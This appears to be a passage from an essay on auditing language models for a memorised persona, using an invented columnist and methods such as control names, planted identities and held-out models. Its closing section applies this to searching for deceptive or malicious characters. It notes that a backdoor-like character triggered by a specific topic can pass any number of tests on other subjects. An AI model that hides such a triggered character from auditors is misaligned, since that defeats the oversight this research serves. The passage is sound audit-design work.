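Results pooled over many people can hide how exposed one person is. Brännvall and colleagues cite a case in which an attack found 4% of all records but identified the most exposed one 99.9% of the time. They therefore ask for separate results on the most vulnerable records. They also describe a company that tests its model, finds nothing significant, and later receives an erasure request from one person. The company can infer very little about that person from the pooled result.

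Timing matters most for published weights, because a company can't tighten access to a model or withdraw it once others have downloaded the weights. A company that offers its model only as a service can still do both when somebody invents a stronger attack, although users keep the answers they already have. A company that publishes weights can allow for this by testing against an attacker who knows more than a real one would, but that gives no protection against a better method of attack.

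### An audit for Wendy Orrock

No published audit appears to test for a whole persona. An auditor could build one from established methods and some new ones, with separate tests for facts, exact words, style and judgement.

| Step | Who can do it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the probes in advance | Any auditor | Established |
| Use matched control people | Any auditor | Established for records; a proposal for personas |
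| Compare her name with a description | Any auditor | A proposal |
| Plant test identities | Records auditor | Established for records and facts; a proposal for styles |
| Compare smaller models with and without her data | Records auditor | Established for documents; a proposal for whole people |
| Check fine-tuning data and marketing | Records auditor; anyone can read the adverts | Established as document review; a proposal as evidence of replication |

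Before starting, the auditor turns off web search and any memory feature, and detaches any adapter where possible. The auditor then writes down the prompts, the scoring and the result that would count as a find. Otherwise it is too easy to try fifty prompts and report only the best. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), an audit of three commercial models on another subject, is a good precedent. It used 300 groups of test items to develop hypotheses, locked them and the analysis plan with a digital fingerprint, and then ran the other 695 groups once. Orrock's auditor could likewise develop prompts on half of her columns and save the other half for the test.

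To test for facts, the auditor could ask the model the same question about the quarrel under 100 names, Orrock's and 99 invented ones, each with her job and town. If the model contains no information about her, her name should not produce "2014" more often than the others do, and it has about a one in a hundred chance of ranking first. This adapts the ranking argument used for canaries, but nobody drew Orrock's name at random, so the invented names have to be about as common as hers and sound as if they come from the same region.

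For style, the blind comparison between her name and a description needs many columns. With 40 pairs, 26 correct choices by readers who know her work would be enough to rule out guessing at the 5% level, but the test would reliably detect an effect only if readers could pick the right column about 75% of the time. With 400 pairs, it could detect a rate of 58%. Real colleagues such as Pell make a useful second control. If readers match the "Orrock" columns to Pell as often as to her, her name has produced the general style of a seaside columnist rather than her own.

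Planted identities show whether these probes work. Before training, the company adds several invented columnists to the data, some with ten columns and some with nine hundred, and the auditor later tests for them as for Orrock. If the probes miss an invented columnist with nine hundred columns, their failure to find Orrock means little. Wei and colleagues used the same approach with invented biographies and chats. Results for planted identities may not apply to real people, particularly if another language model wrote the invented columns. The method also can't be used on a model that has already been trained.

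The with-and-without comparison would use smaller models and randomize by person instead of by document. With 200 columnists and twenty models, the company could, for each columnist, include all of their work in ten randomly chosen models and leave it out of the other ten, so the same twenty models would serve for everyone. If Orrock's name elicits her persona only in the models trained on her columns, that is good evidence that her columns can produce the effect. If it does so in neither group, the models may have been too small.

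Finally, the records auditor reads the fine-tuning data, the training data labels and the company's internal tests. A single page affects a model much more in fine-tuning than in pre-training. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on emails. Given the preceding text, one model could complete 34% of the phone numbers that had appeared only once, and the other could complete 45%. The company's marketing is evidence only of what the product is for.

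An auditor's report should allow for an undecided result. Bank regulators allow for one when they check a bank's risk model against 250 past observations. They sort the results into three zones, and for results in the middle zone they ask for more information before acting. For each part of the persona, an auditor could report that the test found it, that the test did not find it but probably would have if it were there, or that the test was too weak to tell either way.

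### Searching for harmful characters

Brännvall and colleagues write about privacy, but their argument for validating tests applies equally to safety researchers who search a model for a deceptive or malicious character. A search that finds nothing may have been too weak. To check, researchers could train a copy of the model to play a known harmful character under known conditions, then see whether auditors who haven't been told the conditions find it.

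By the same arithmetic, after 300 independent harmless answers, the true rate of harmful ones could still be about 1%, or 100,000 a day in a product that handles ten million conversations a day. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million takes about three million harmless answers. Even that many help only if the prompts resemble those that bring the character out. A model that changes character whenever someone mentions the 2024 Olympics could pass any number of tests on other subjects. An average over many characters could also hide a single dangerous one, just as pooled privacy results can hide the most exposed person.

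The parts of Orrock's audit that trace a likeness to her matter much less to safety researchers, who often have no name to put in the prompt and no single person's data to leave out. They also don't need to show that a character is specific to anyone, since a malicious character is dangerous whether the model learned it from one man's letters or from thousands of crime novels.
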